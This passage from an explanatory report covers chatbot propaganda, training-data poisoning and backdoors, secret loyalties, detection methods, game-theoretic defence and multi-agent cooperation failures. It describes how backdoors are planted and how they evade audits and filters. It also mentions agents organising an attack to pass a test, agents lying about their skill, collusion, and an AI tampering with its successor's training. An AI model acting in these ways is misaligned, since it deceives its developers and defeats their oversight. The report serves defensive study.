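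The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), an American think tank, reported a higher number. It asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts and found what it called state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers. But it put Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster, in the same category as Pravda, and an answer can cite an outlet without repeating a falsehood. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on false claims from the news in general and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.

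### Does it change what people believe?

Experiments give some reason to worry. Schroeder and colleagues cite work showing that language models can write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. They also cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which a chatbot argued with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The experiment shows that a conversation with a machine can shift a firmly held belief, but the chatbot was arguing for the truth, so it does not show that lies would work equally well.

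However, the participants had agreed to that conversation, whereas a propagandist first has to get someone's attention. If an article changed the minds of one in twenty readers, a site with 955 visitors a month would change at most 48 minds a month, however many articles it published. AI has made propaganda much cheaper to write, but the exposed operations suggest that finding an audience is still difficult.

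Misleading chatbots could be worthwhile for propagandists because chatbots already have large audiences. If one in 100,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users asked about a particular false story, that would be 1,000 people. At the rates in the two Pravda audits, between 50 and 340 of them would get an answer that supported the story. The true number could be much larger or smaller because researchers outside the AI companies have little data on what people ask.

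Armenia's election in June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge the effect of a whole campaign. NewsGuard (2025) had found 18 false claims about the country's government, with 45 million views across 11 platforms. The prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won anyway. Marinier and Châtelet (2026), in *Noise Without Effect*, found that when a user in France searched TikTok for his name, most of the videos shown were hostile to him. They also found that many of the most recommended accounts used AI-generated video, though this did not necessarily bring them more views.

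Neither Pashinyan's victory nor the 45 million views show whether the campaign had an effect. He might have won by more without it. One person can account for many views, and people can buy fake ones. The Turkish company's software in Malaysia, for instance, let its operator set how many artificial views a politician should receive.

The small audiences in company reports may also be misleading. Anthropic often sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, so some campaigns failed because the company banned them early. Companies also cannot see work done on models they don't run. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a Chinese operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned of it because someone involved used ChatGPT to polish progress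 reports.

A campaign can also do serious harm without a large audience. The operators who impersonated the Iranian activist compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Iran arrests dissidents, so a leak could endanger the people profiled, even if the campaign changed nobody's political views.

### Ranking sources and filling gaps

Developers can tell a chatbot to ignore known propaganda sites or to trust them less. Some also remove the sites from training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes for the Pravda network and other outlets under EU sanctions. This takes little effort, and it would stop a chatbot from lending the sites credibility by linking to them. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, chatbots still presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports" in about a third of the Pravda links that did not support a false claim.

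NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding web addresses, and that blocking all of them would leave the original sources of its stories online. A longer blocklist can also exclude too much. If a developer blocked every outlet in FDD's broad category, its chatbot would lose Al Jazeera's reporting as well as Pravda's.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should warn users, and the chatbots that rely on them, when a question falls into a data void. A chatbot that received this warning could say it had found no reliable reports, which would answer the Truth Social question better than a confident explanation. They also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance, though nobody can write accurate articles about every story a propagandist might invent.

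### Spotting coordination and proving identity

Platforms can look for accounts that act together instead of judging whether each post is true. They then don't have to rule on political arguments, and they can catch fake accounts even when the stories those accounts spread are true. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to do this continuously, with outside audits, but they expect swarms to learn to imitate real movements. Real movements also post in sudden bursts, so a detector can wrongly flag protesters as bots.

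Even a fairly accurate detector would often mistake real people for fake accounts. Suppose 1% of a platform's million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of real people. It would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones. The platform could check each flagged account before acting, but that takes time and money, and the platform may have little reason to do it because fake accounts make its audience look larger to advertisers.

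Platforms could make fake accounts more expensive by asking users to prove that they are human, perhaps with cryptographic methods that let them keep posting anonymously. But millions of people have no identity documents, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and a badly designed system could expose dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues still consider such checks one of the most promising ways to raise the cost of manipulation.

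They also recommend going after the businesses that sell it. This fits the French and Turkish cases, where commercial firms ran the fake accounts and websites. Sharing information helps too. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the one in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group.

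## Can a model be corrupted while it is being trained?

An attacker can corrupt a model during training by tampering with the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. The attacker can use this to teach the model a false belief or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present. A developer can block a chatbot from reading a propaganda site, but it is much harder to undo the effect of material the model has already learned from, and the developer may have to train the model again from the start.

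### Who could plant the material?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. Anyone who publishes online can try to get material into that collection, but the developer decides which pages to keep. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant with smaller sets of example answers and ratings, most of them private. An attacker usually needs an insider, or a contractor who supplies the examples, to tamper with this data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, note that an insider can also study the developer's filters and write material that gets past them.

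Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, ahead of disloyal employees and terrorist groups. They mostly rule out criminals, because ransomware pays better for less work. They also worry that an AI system might one day tamper with the training of its successor.

Real cases are scarce. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned from. The text reportedly let users get round the model's safeguards. But Pliny, who has the most reason to say the attack worked, co-wrote the account they cite.

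Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. Testers ask a model many questions and look for bad answers, but a backdoored model gives normal answers until someone uses the trigger. If the trigger is a five-word sequence from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities. A tester who tried a billion of them at random would have one chance in 100 billion of finding it.

### The 250-document study

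Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

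The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These taught the model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The team also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of clean text, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. They trained each set-up with three different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

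They then had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable the resulting text was. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger caused a rise of more than 200 in models of every size, and the same models wrote normally without it.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so it is easy to work out how many an attacker would have needed under the old assumption:

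| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,000 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 250 |

If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays constant as models grow, the attacker's work stays the same while the defender has more text to check. Under the old assumption, bigger models would be safer because poisoning them would take more work. For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

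The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. It also held in post-training, where the team taught a model to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

However, writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. Anthropic adds that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting a chosen page into the training data, not by the number of documents they can write. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make it longer.

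### From a web page to a working backdoor

Developers discard most of the web before training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's page would reach the training data. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections. Text-extraction software kept 72% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible for a bot. But the researchers only simulated the comments and could not see real sites' spam protections, so the true rate may be lower.

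Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor could survive into a finished agent. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, then turned each model into an agent with clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program from the attacker's server on the user's machine. They gave each agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

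The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, ran the program for 92.7% of requests when the trigger was ordinary text that a victim's own files might contain, and for 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the program. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about the same as clean ones on standard ability tests after pretraining (58.5% against 58.3%), so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

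This attack needed much more material than the gibberish one. The 0.1% share came to about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent ran the program for only 1.4% of requests. At Graf and colleagues' survival rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get half a million documents into the data. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to what a serious attack on an agent would require.

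The evidence on larger models is mixed. Hu and colleagues' attack worked better on larger models, rising from 13.1% for the smallest to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues taught models to prefer one brand to another and found the reverse after post-training. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on people's preferences switched off a backdoor that had made models answer harmful requests.

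One possible explanation is that clean training mostly corrects the behaviour it covers. Preference training rewards harmless answers, which works directly against a backdoor that produces harmful ones, and ordinary conversation gives a model practice at comparing products fairly. But Hu and colleagues' clean training did not cover how the model should respond when the trigger appeared.

Backdoors can exist in models above 13 billion parameters. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose makers planted harmless triggers that change the output language. The largest has 24 billion parameters, and the triggers work up to 99% of the time. This does not establish how few documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a model of that size.

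### Secret loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Such a model uses more judgement than one with a backdoor, which normally ties one trigger to one action. For example, it might give honest advice to everyone except officials deciding whether to buy from that actor's company.

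*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists hostile states and executives at AI companies among those a model might secretly serve. It also mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour is worrying, but it would be a secret loyalty only if someone had caused it deliberately.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow loyalty. They trained models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help that politician, the model encouraged the user to act. It did this in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

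Training the model to have the loyalty took about 60,000 examples, while a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase took fewer than 1,000 on the same kind of model. The researchers added the loyalty in post-training, so an attacker copying this approach would probably need inside access.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways. None of the methods detected it when the auditors knew only that a model might be loyal to someone, or when they knew which kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best result was detection in 17% of attempts on one model. An auditor could check every plausible politician, company and government, but this would take a lot of work.

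Banerjee and Aarne describe a more frightening version, still hypothetical, in which a model schemes for its master in many situations, needs no trigger and adapts to avoid discovery. They say current models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this. That judgement looks less secure since OpenAI's agents organised themselves to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, although those agents were trying to pass a test and nobody had trained them to serve a hidden master. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together. One is that the master can train the loyalty into the model at all, which Lamerton and Roger have shown only for a narrow case.

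### Checking the data

Developers can record where each document came from and trust some sources less. Graf and colleagues suggest extra scrutiny for pages where strangers can post without logging in, and for comments that appear between two saved copies of a page. They did not test these ideas. They did find that having another model rewrite web text before training, as some developers already do, removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document study but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

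Filters make an attacker's work harder, but they have to be very accurate. If 250 documents must survive a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to supply 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and point out that this is still a tiny share of the training data for a very large model. They treat this as a weakness of filters, but the filter still multiplies the attacker's work by a thousand. At Graf and colleagues' survival rate, the attacker would have to try about 190 million pages. The calculation assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every document. An attacker who finds a kind of text that the filter always misses needs to supply only 250.

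Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 training conversations for signs of poison. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven that the model rated most suspicious were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, so was one of the three rated most suspicious. This method works only if the sample contains some poison. In the 250-document study, only about one document in a million was poisoned in the largest training set, assuming the clean documents averaged 1,000 tokens, so a monitor would have to read nearly the whole set.

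Some poisoned training data also looks harmless to a careful reader. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences of this sort against an attack that made models favour a chosen country, politician or religion, and none reliably stopped it. Even an AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples.

But this attack's success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data might therefore help here, though it did little against the gibberish backdoor.

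### Searching the finished model

Developers can also check a model for poisoning after training, and Microsoft published a scanner for this in February 2026. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that a useful scanner must work when the trigger and its effect are unknown. The scanner looks for side effects of poisoning. According to The Hacker News (2026), when the trigger appears in a prompt, a poisoned model tends to concentrate on it, and the model's answers become much less random. Poisoned models also tend to repeat pieces of the poisoned text they memorised, which can include the trigger.

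*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result for backdoors with a fixed output, but 13 models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with the context.

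A method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a hidden trigger without activating the backdoor, which at least gives investigators somewhere to start. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several approaches and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A developer with a flagged model may have to choose between discarding expensive work and releasing a model it does not understand.

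Inspecting a model's internal calculations may work better than questioning it, as Lamerton and Roger suggest, but investigators need to know what to look for. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a Gaperon model with a trigger that switches it from English to French. A language detector applied to the model's internal signals still classified them as English through most of the later layers.

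### Security inside the lab

None of these checks helps if an insider can switch them off or replace the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve changes to training data and new releases, and that developers keep logs nobody can secretly edit. A developer can also compare a digital fingerprint of the approved model with that of the model customers are using. This would expose a swapped model, but not one that was poisoned before the developer approved it. Staff can plant known bad samples to test whether the filters catch them.

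Banerjee and Aarne report no trials of these measures and acknowledge that many of them slow research. The measures are weakest against senior executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

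## What can a defender guarantee against a hostile opponent?

A developer can't inspect every training document, and a security team can't watch every system all the time. Both have to leave something unchecked, and an opponent who finds out what it is can attack there. A defender can use game theory to work out how well it can still do if the opponent knows its plan. The best result it can guarantee is its maximin value, which was zero for Ana in the café game. When results are counted as losses instead of gains, the same idea is called minimax, and the value is the lowest limit a defender can guarantee on its average loss, whatever the opponent does.

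### One guard and two systems

Suppose a company runs two systems, one worth 8 and the other worth 4, and has enough staff to guard only one at a time. An attacker chooses one to attack. The company loses the value of that system if it is unguarded, and otherwise loses nothing:

| | Attack on the first system | Attack on the second system |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard the first** | 0 | 4 |
| **Guard the second** | 8 | 0 |

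If the company always guards the first system, an attacker who knows this attacks the second, and the company loses 4. Always guarding the second is worse, because the company then loses 8.

The company can do better by choosing at random each day. If it guards the first system with probability *p*, the average loss is 8(1 − *p*) from an attack on the first and 4*p* from an attack on the second. Both equal 8/3, or about 2.67, when *p* is 2/3. At any other *p*, one of the two attacks causes a larger average loss. Tossing a fair coin, for example, would let the attacker cause an average loss of 4, no better than the fixed plan.

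The attacker can know that the company guards the first system with probability 2/3, but must not know which system it is guarding today. An attacker who knows that will always attack the unguarded one. If the company kept randomising, it would then lose 4 two-thirds of the time and 8 the rest, an average of about 5.33. Its best plan is to go back to always guarding the first system and losing 4.

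### Von Neumann's theorem

The attacker gains nothing in this example by responding after the company commits to its probabilities. If the attacker had to commit first, it could attack the first system with probability 1/3, and the company's average loss would be 8/3 whichever system it guarded. This is the same average loss that the company can guarantee not to exceed when it commits first.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this always happens in a zero-sum game if each side has a finite number of actions and can choose among them at random. Write *p* for the defender's probabilities, *q* for the attacker's and *U*(*p*, *q*) for the defender's average payoff. The theorem is then:

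max<sub>*p*</sub> min<sub>*q*</sub> *U*(*p*, *q*) = min<sub>*q*</sub> max<sub>*p*</sub> *U*(*p*, *q*)

When both sides play optimally, the expected payoff is the same whether the defender or the attacker commits first to a set of probabilities. This payoff is the value of the game. As von Stengel explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022), each side may know the other's probabilities but not the action the other has drawn.

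Moving second can't hurt, because a player can ignore what it has learned and do what it would have done anyway. The surprising part of the theorem is that moving first doesn't hurt either. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, the mathematician Émile Borel had proved this for small games but thought it false for larger ones.

Zhao and de Raaij (2026) show why the minimax theorem is true by imagining the same game played many times, in *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning*, their notes for a Harvard course. In each round, the defender announces its probabilities and the attacker makes the best reply. The defender then lowers the probability of each action according to the loss that action would have caused. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the defender has *n* actions, its total loss after *T* rounds is at most 2√(*T* ln *n*) more than that of the best single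 action in hindsight. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the difference is at most 0.017 a round.

We can treat the attacker's replies over all the rounds as one random strategy. The best single action against that strategy does at least as well as a defender who moves second could guarantee. The learning defender nearly matches that action, despite moving first in every round. If moving first carried any fixed disadvantage, however small, the learning defender would eventually get closer to the second mover's guarantee than that disadvantage allows, which is a contradiction.

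The theorem is useful to a defender partly because it shows when to stop looking for a better plan. Our company can guarantee an average loss of at most 8/3, and no other way of choosing between the two systems guarantees a lower average loss.

### Choosing among candidates when one is lying

The same reasoning applies to choosing whom to trust. *Byzantine Game Theory* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes a game show with four boxes labelled 8, 7, 5 and 4. You may open one box. One of the four is empty, and each of the others contains the amount on its label. A company choosing an AI agent for a job has a similar problem if each agent reports its own skill and one is lying and useless.

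Always picking the same candidate guarantees nothing, since that candidate may be the liar. Picking at random gives a better guarantee:

| How to choose | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|
| Always the same candidate | 0 |
| 8 or 7, with equal probability | 3.5 |
| 8 or 7, with probabilities 7/15 and 8/15 | 3.73 |
| 8, 7 or 5, with probabilities 35/131, 40/131 and 56/131 | 4.27 |
| All four, with probabilities 35/201, 40/201, 56/201 and 70/201 | 4.18 |

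In the best of these, the probabilities are in proportion to 1/8, 1/7 and 1/5, so the candidate with the lowest claim is the most likely choice. Each candidate then contributes the same amount to the average, so the company does equally well whichever of the three is lying. For one liar, the guarantee from the top *i* candidates is (*i* − 1) divided by the sum of 1/*v* over their reported values *v*. Adding another candidate helps only if its reported value is higher than the guarantee so far. Adding the candidate claiming 5 therefore raises the guarantee from 3.73 to 4.27, but adding the one claiming 4 would lower it.

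Constantinescu and Wattenhofer assume that the company knows how many liars there could be. With two liars among the four, their formula gives a guarantee of 2.79, and with three it gives only 1.39. If the company doesn't know the number, it has to guess or plan for three.

The guarantee is also only an average. If the liar is the candidate claiming 5, the company picks it about 43% of the time and gets nothing. That may be acceptable for a company that hires agents for hundreds of small jobs, but not for one that needs a single agent to run a power station. A company that can combine the work of two agents can guarantee 7 without any randomness by always picking the candidates claiming 8 and 7, because at most one of them is lying.

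Real agents could also do harm, not just fail to contribute. Suppose the liar steals data and does damage worth 10 whenever the company picks it. With the probabilities that guaranteed 4.27, the company's average falls to exactly zero if the liar is the one claiming 5. Choosing among all four candidates with suitable probabilities would raise the guarantee to about 1.9, so it is now worth including the candidate that was previously not worth considering.

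The rule gives honest agents a reason to lie too. An agent worth 8 has a 27% chance of being chosen, but could raise this to 29% by claiming to be worth 7. The puzzle leaves this out by assuming that everyone except the liar reports accurately. A company would usually do better to test the agents than to rely on their claims, though an agent might behave well only during the test.

### When the defender commits first

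In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few guards commits to a random schedule, and an attacker studies the schedule before choosing a target. The attacker learns the probabilities but not where the guards will be on a given day. In a zero-sum game, committing to the best schedule is the same as playing maximin, as Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. But they add that the games used in practice are not zero-sum. An attacker may, for example, care about the attack's cost or propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender.

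Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards. In each pair of payoffs below, the first applies if the target is guarded and the second if it is not. The last column follows from the others:

| Target | Defender's payoffs | Attacker's payoffs | Probability of a guard | Defender's average if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1/2 | −0.5 |
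| 2 | −1, −2 | −4, 2 | 1/3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0, −3 | −4, 4 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2, −10 | −5, 10 | 2/3 | −4.67 |

With this schedule, the attacker gets an average of zero from every target. The defender can then guard target 1 slightly less often so that the attacker prefers it. An attack there does the least harm, and the defender loses only about 0.5.

This works only if the defender is right about what the attacker wants. If the attacker has some private reason to prefer target 4, the defender would lose 4.67 on average. A more cautious defender could keep one guard on target 4 and divide the other's time equally between targets 2 and 3. It would then lose at most 2 on average, whatever the attacker wanted. But if the original guess was right, the attacker would go for target 1 and the cautious defender would lose 1 instead of 0.5.

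Some attackers don't study the defender's schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender often doesn't need a different plan for them. If a guard who can cover a group of targets could also cover any part of that group, the schedule designed for an attacker who studies it is also a Nash equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. This can fail when an attacker strikes several targets at once, which is easier with a team of AI agents than with a team of people.

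### What patrols in the field showed

Los Angeles International Airport began using a system of this kind in 2007 to place police checkpoints and dog patrols. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system's designers worked out the payoffs with airport safety experts, mainly from the number of people who might die in an attack on each terminal. The US air marshals adopted a similar system in 2009 to decide which flights to protect, and the Coast Guard later used one for its patrols.

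*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a proven record that has saved the US government over $100 million. The evidence that the systems stop attacks is thinner. Terrorist attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can tell from their absence whether a schedule is working. Los Angeles police seized more guns and drugs after the system arrived, and the Coast Guard reported more illicit activity in a port even though it had not added patrols. Both changes are encouraging, but other causes could explain them.

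According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the only one of these systems that anyone had truly evaluated in the field was one for catching people who travel without a ticket on the Los Angeles metro. Fare dodgers are common enough to count. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014) report a trial over 21 weekdays in which pairs of officers followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days and uniformly random ones on the other 10. The officers did not know which kind they had:

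| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic schedule | Uniformly random schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Fare dodgers caught | 15.52 | 9.55 |

Officers caught about 60% more people with the game-theoretic schedules than with the random ones, even though they overrode the random schedules on most days to go somewhere they thought more promising. They never overrode the game-theoretic schedules. But they caught about 16% of the passengers they checked under either schedule, so nearly all of the improvement came from checking more people. Only the game-theoretic schedules used passenger numbers to send officers to busier places.

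The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well a schedule works against people who study it. As Delle Fave and colleagues acknowledge, passengers had too little time to learn the pattern. The researchers also didn't compare their schedules with sending officers to the busiest stations every day. That might have caught just as many people for three weeks, until regular passengers noticed.

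The metro work also showed that a plan has to allow for interruptions. In five earlier trials, officers had to abandon their fixed schedules four times, for example because they stopped to write a citation and missed the next train. For the 21-day trial, the researchers gave officers a phone app that worked out a new schedule from wherever they were.

Patrols against poachers provide more data, because poachers leave snares behind. In an eight-month test in a Ugandan national park, rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas a model had rated high risk as in areas it had rated low risk. This is good evidence that the model could predict where poachers go, but it doesn't separate the benefit of prediction from that of randomising the patrols.

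### What AI deployment lacks

Kim and colleagues suggest using these games to oversee AI systems. For example, a developer may have time to recheck only some of the ratings it uses in post-training. If it always rechecks the newest raters, a long-serving rater can poison the data with little risk of being caught. Random rechecks expose every rater to that risk, and the developer can recheck more often where a bad rating would do more harm. Kim and colleagues also propose using the games to divide evaluators among subjects such as medicine and coding, and to decide which model should handle which task. They have not tested any of these proposals.

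A defender can calculate a guarantee only against the attacks on its list. Sinha and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete list in computer security, because of zero-days and because the software keeps changing. If our company has forgotten a third system worth 6, an attacker who finds it can take 6 every time, and the guarantee of 8/3 no longer holds. Attacks written in ordinary language make the list far longer. The number of possible emails of a given length is finite, so von Neumann's theorem applies in principle, but a defender would have to group them into types. EchoLeak succeeded with a type that Microsoft's classifier did not recognise. Training a model against its own automated attacker can lengthen the list but can't prove that it is complete.

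The defender also has to know how much harm each attack would do. Airport planners could start from passenger numbers, but a developer would have to estimate how much a poisoned rating changes a model's behaviour and how much harm follows. Wrong estimates can increase the loss. If the company's second system is really worth 10 instead of 4, guarding the first with probability 2/3 allows an average loss of 6.67, while the right probabilities would have kept it to 4.44. Maximin requires knowing only the defender's own losses. Steering an attacker towards a harmless target also requires knowing the attacker's payoffs, and an AI company often doesn't know who is attacking it.

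Finally, the attacker must not see the random draw. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer note that any random rule is in effect a fixed one against an opponent who knows the draw. Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls the computer it runs on, so they can see or repeat any random choice in its safeguards. The Russian-linked group had a similar advantage when it rebuilt its malware until no security product flagged it, because it knew the result of each check before using the malware on a victim.

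Even when the draw stays secret, an attacker may be able to keep trying. If random checks stop two-thirds of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 98% chance of getting through at least once. Airport police arrest attackers they catch, so those attackers rarely get a second try. An attacker who loses only a free account can open another and try again, so random checks protect an AI service much better if attackers who are caught lose something of value.

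## Why can a few malicious players undo cooperation?

A defender who plans for the worst treats everyone else as a possible enemy. This can be wasteful, because most of the people and AI systems they deal with would rather keep a useful relationship than attack. For example, rival AI companies pass each other evidence of misuse, and agents on a team usually send each other honest results. Game theory can explain how such cooperation lasts without enforcement. But the explanation depends on players caring about their own payoffs, so it can fail when one of them cares only about doing damage.

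### How self-interest can support cooperation

Suppose two companies play a version of the prisoner's dilemma each month, in which they decide whether to share what they have learned about attackers. If both share, each gains 3, and if neither does, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains 0, while the other gains 5 because it gets the information without revealing its own weaknesses. If they played for only one month, each company would do better by keeping quiet whatever the other did, so both would end up with 1.

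If the companies expect to keep dealing with each other, each can promise to share until the other stops, and then never share again. A company that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 this month, but only 1 instead of 3 in every later month. Suppose each values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff now. Sharing forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good as cheating when δ is ½ or more.

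The punishment leaves the cheat with 1 a month, the lowest payoff the other company can force on it. This is the cheat's minimax value, which in a two-player game like this one equals its maximin value. According to the folk theorem, any possible outcome that gives every player more than its minimax value can be the average result of a Nash equilibrium, if the game repeats without end and the players are patient enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a short proof. The proof has everyone follow an agreed plan, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to its minimax value from then on.

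The theorem shows that cooperation can last but doesn't guarantee it, since two companies that never share anything are also in equilibrium. Players also need a reason to carry out a punishment that hurts them as well as its target. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that two patient players can always give each other such a reason, and that larger groups usually can by rewarding those who punish.

A known final month causes another problem. Neither company has a reason to share in that month, so neither has anything to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People often cooperate in such games anyway. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) offers an explanation based on tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. To cheat only at the end, a player has to keep count of the rounds. If using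 memory reduces a player's payoff even slightly and the game is long enough, that loss outweighs the small, distant gain from cheating.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups of AI agents can fail to cooperate even without an attacker. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these failures by the agents' objectives.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but can't work together. Researchers trained one model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in only two.

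In a conflict, agents whose goals differ but overlap reach a result that could have been better for some without being worse for anyone. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which agents share a resource such as a fishery. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is cooperation that other people don't want, as when pricing programs learn to keep prices high at customers' expense.

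Hammond and colleagues treat security separately, as one of seven factors that can lead to these failures. They also point out that an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff in a two-player zero-sum game, as it did for the company that guarded two systems at random, but usually not in games where everyone gains from cooperation. For example, driving on the right is safe only while other drivers do too. This difference helps explain why security matters.

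### When punishment does not deter

Suppose one of the two companies that could share information is a front for an attacker who wants the other to do badly. It never shares, and the threat of losing future payoffs doesn't deter it. The honest company gets 0 in the first month and 1 in each later month. The punishment still limits the honest company's losses, but it can't restore the 3 a month the company would get from cooperation.

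In a larger group, the punishment can do the attacker's work. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a game in which six agents each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by 80%, and all six split it equally. If each agent contributes either everything or nothing, the results are:

| | Each of five honest agents | The sixth agent |
|---|---|---|
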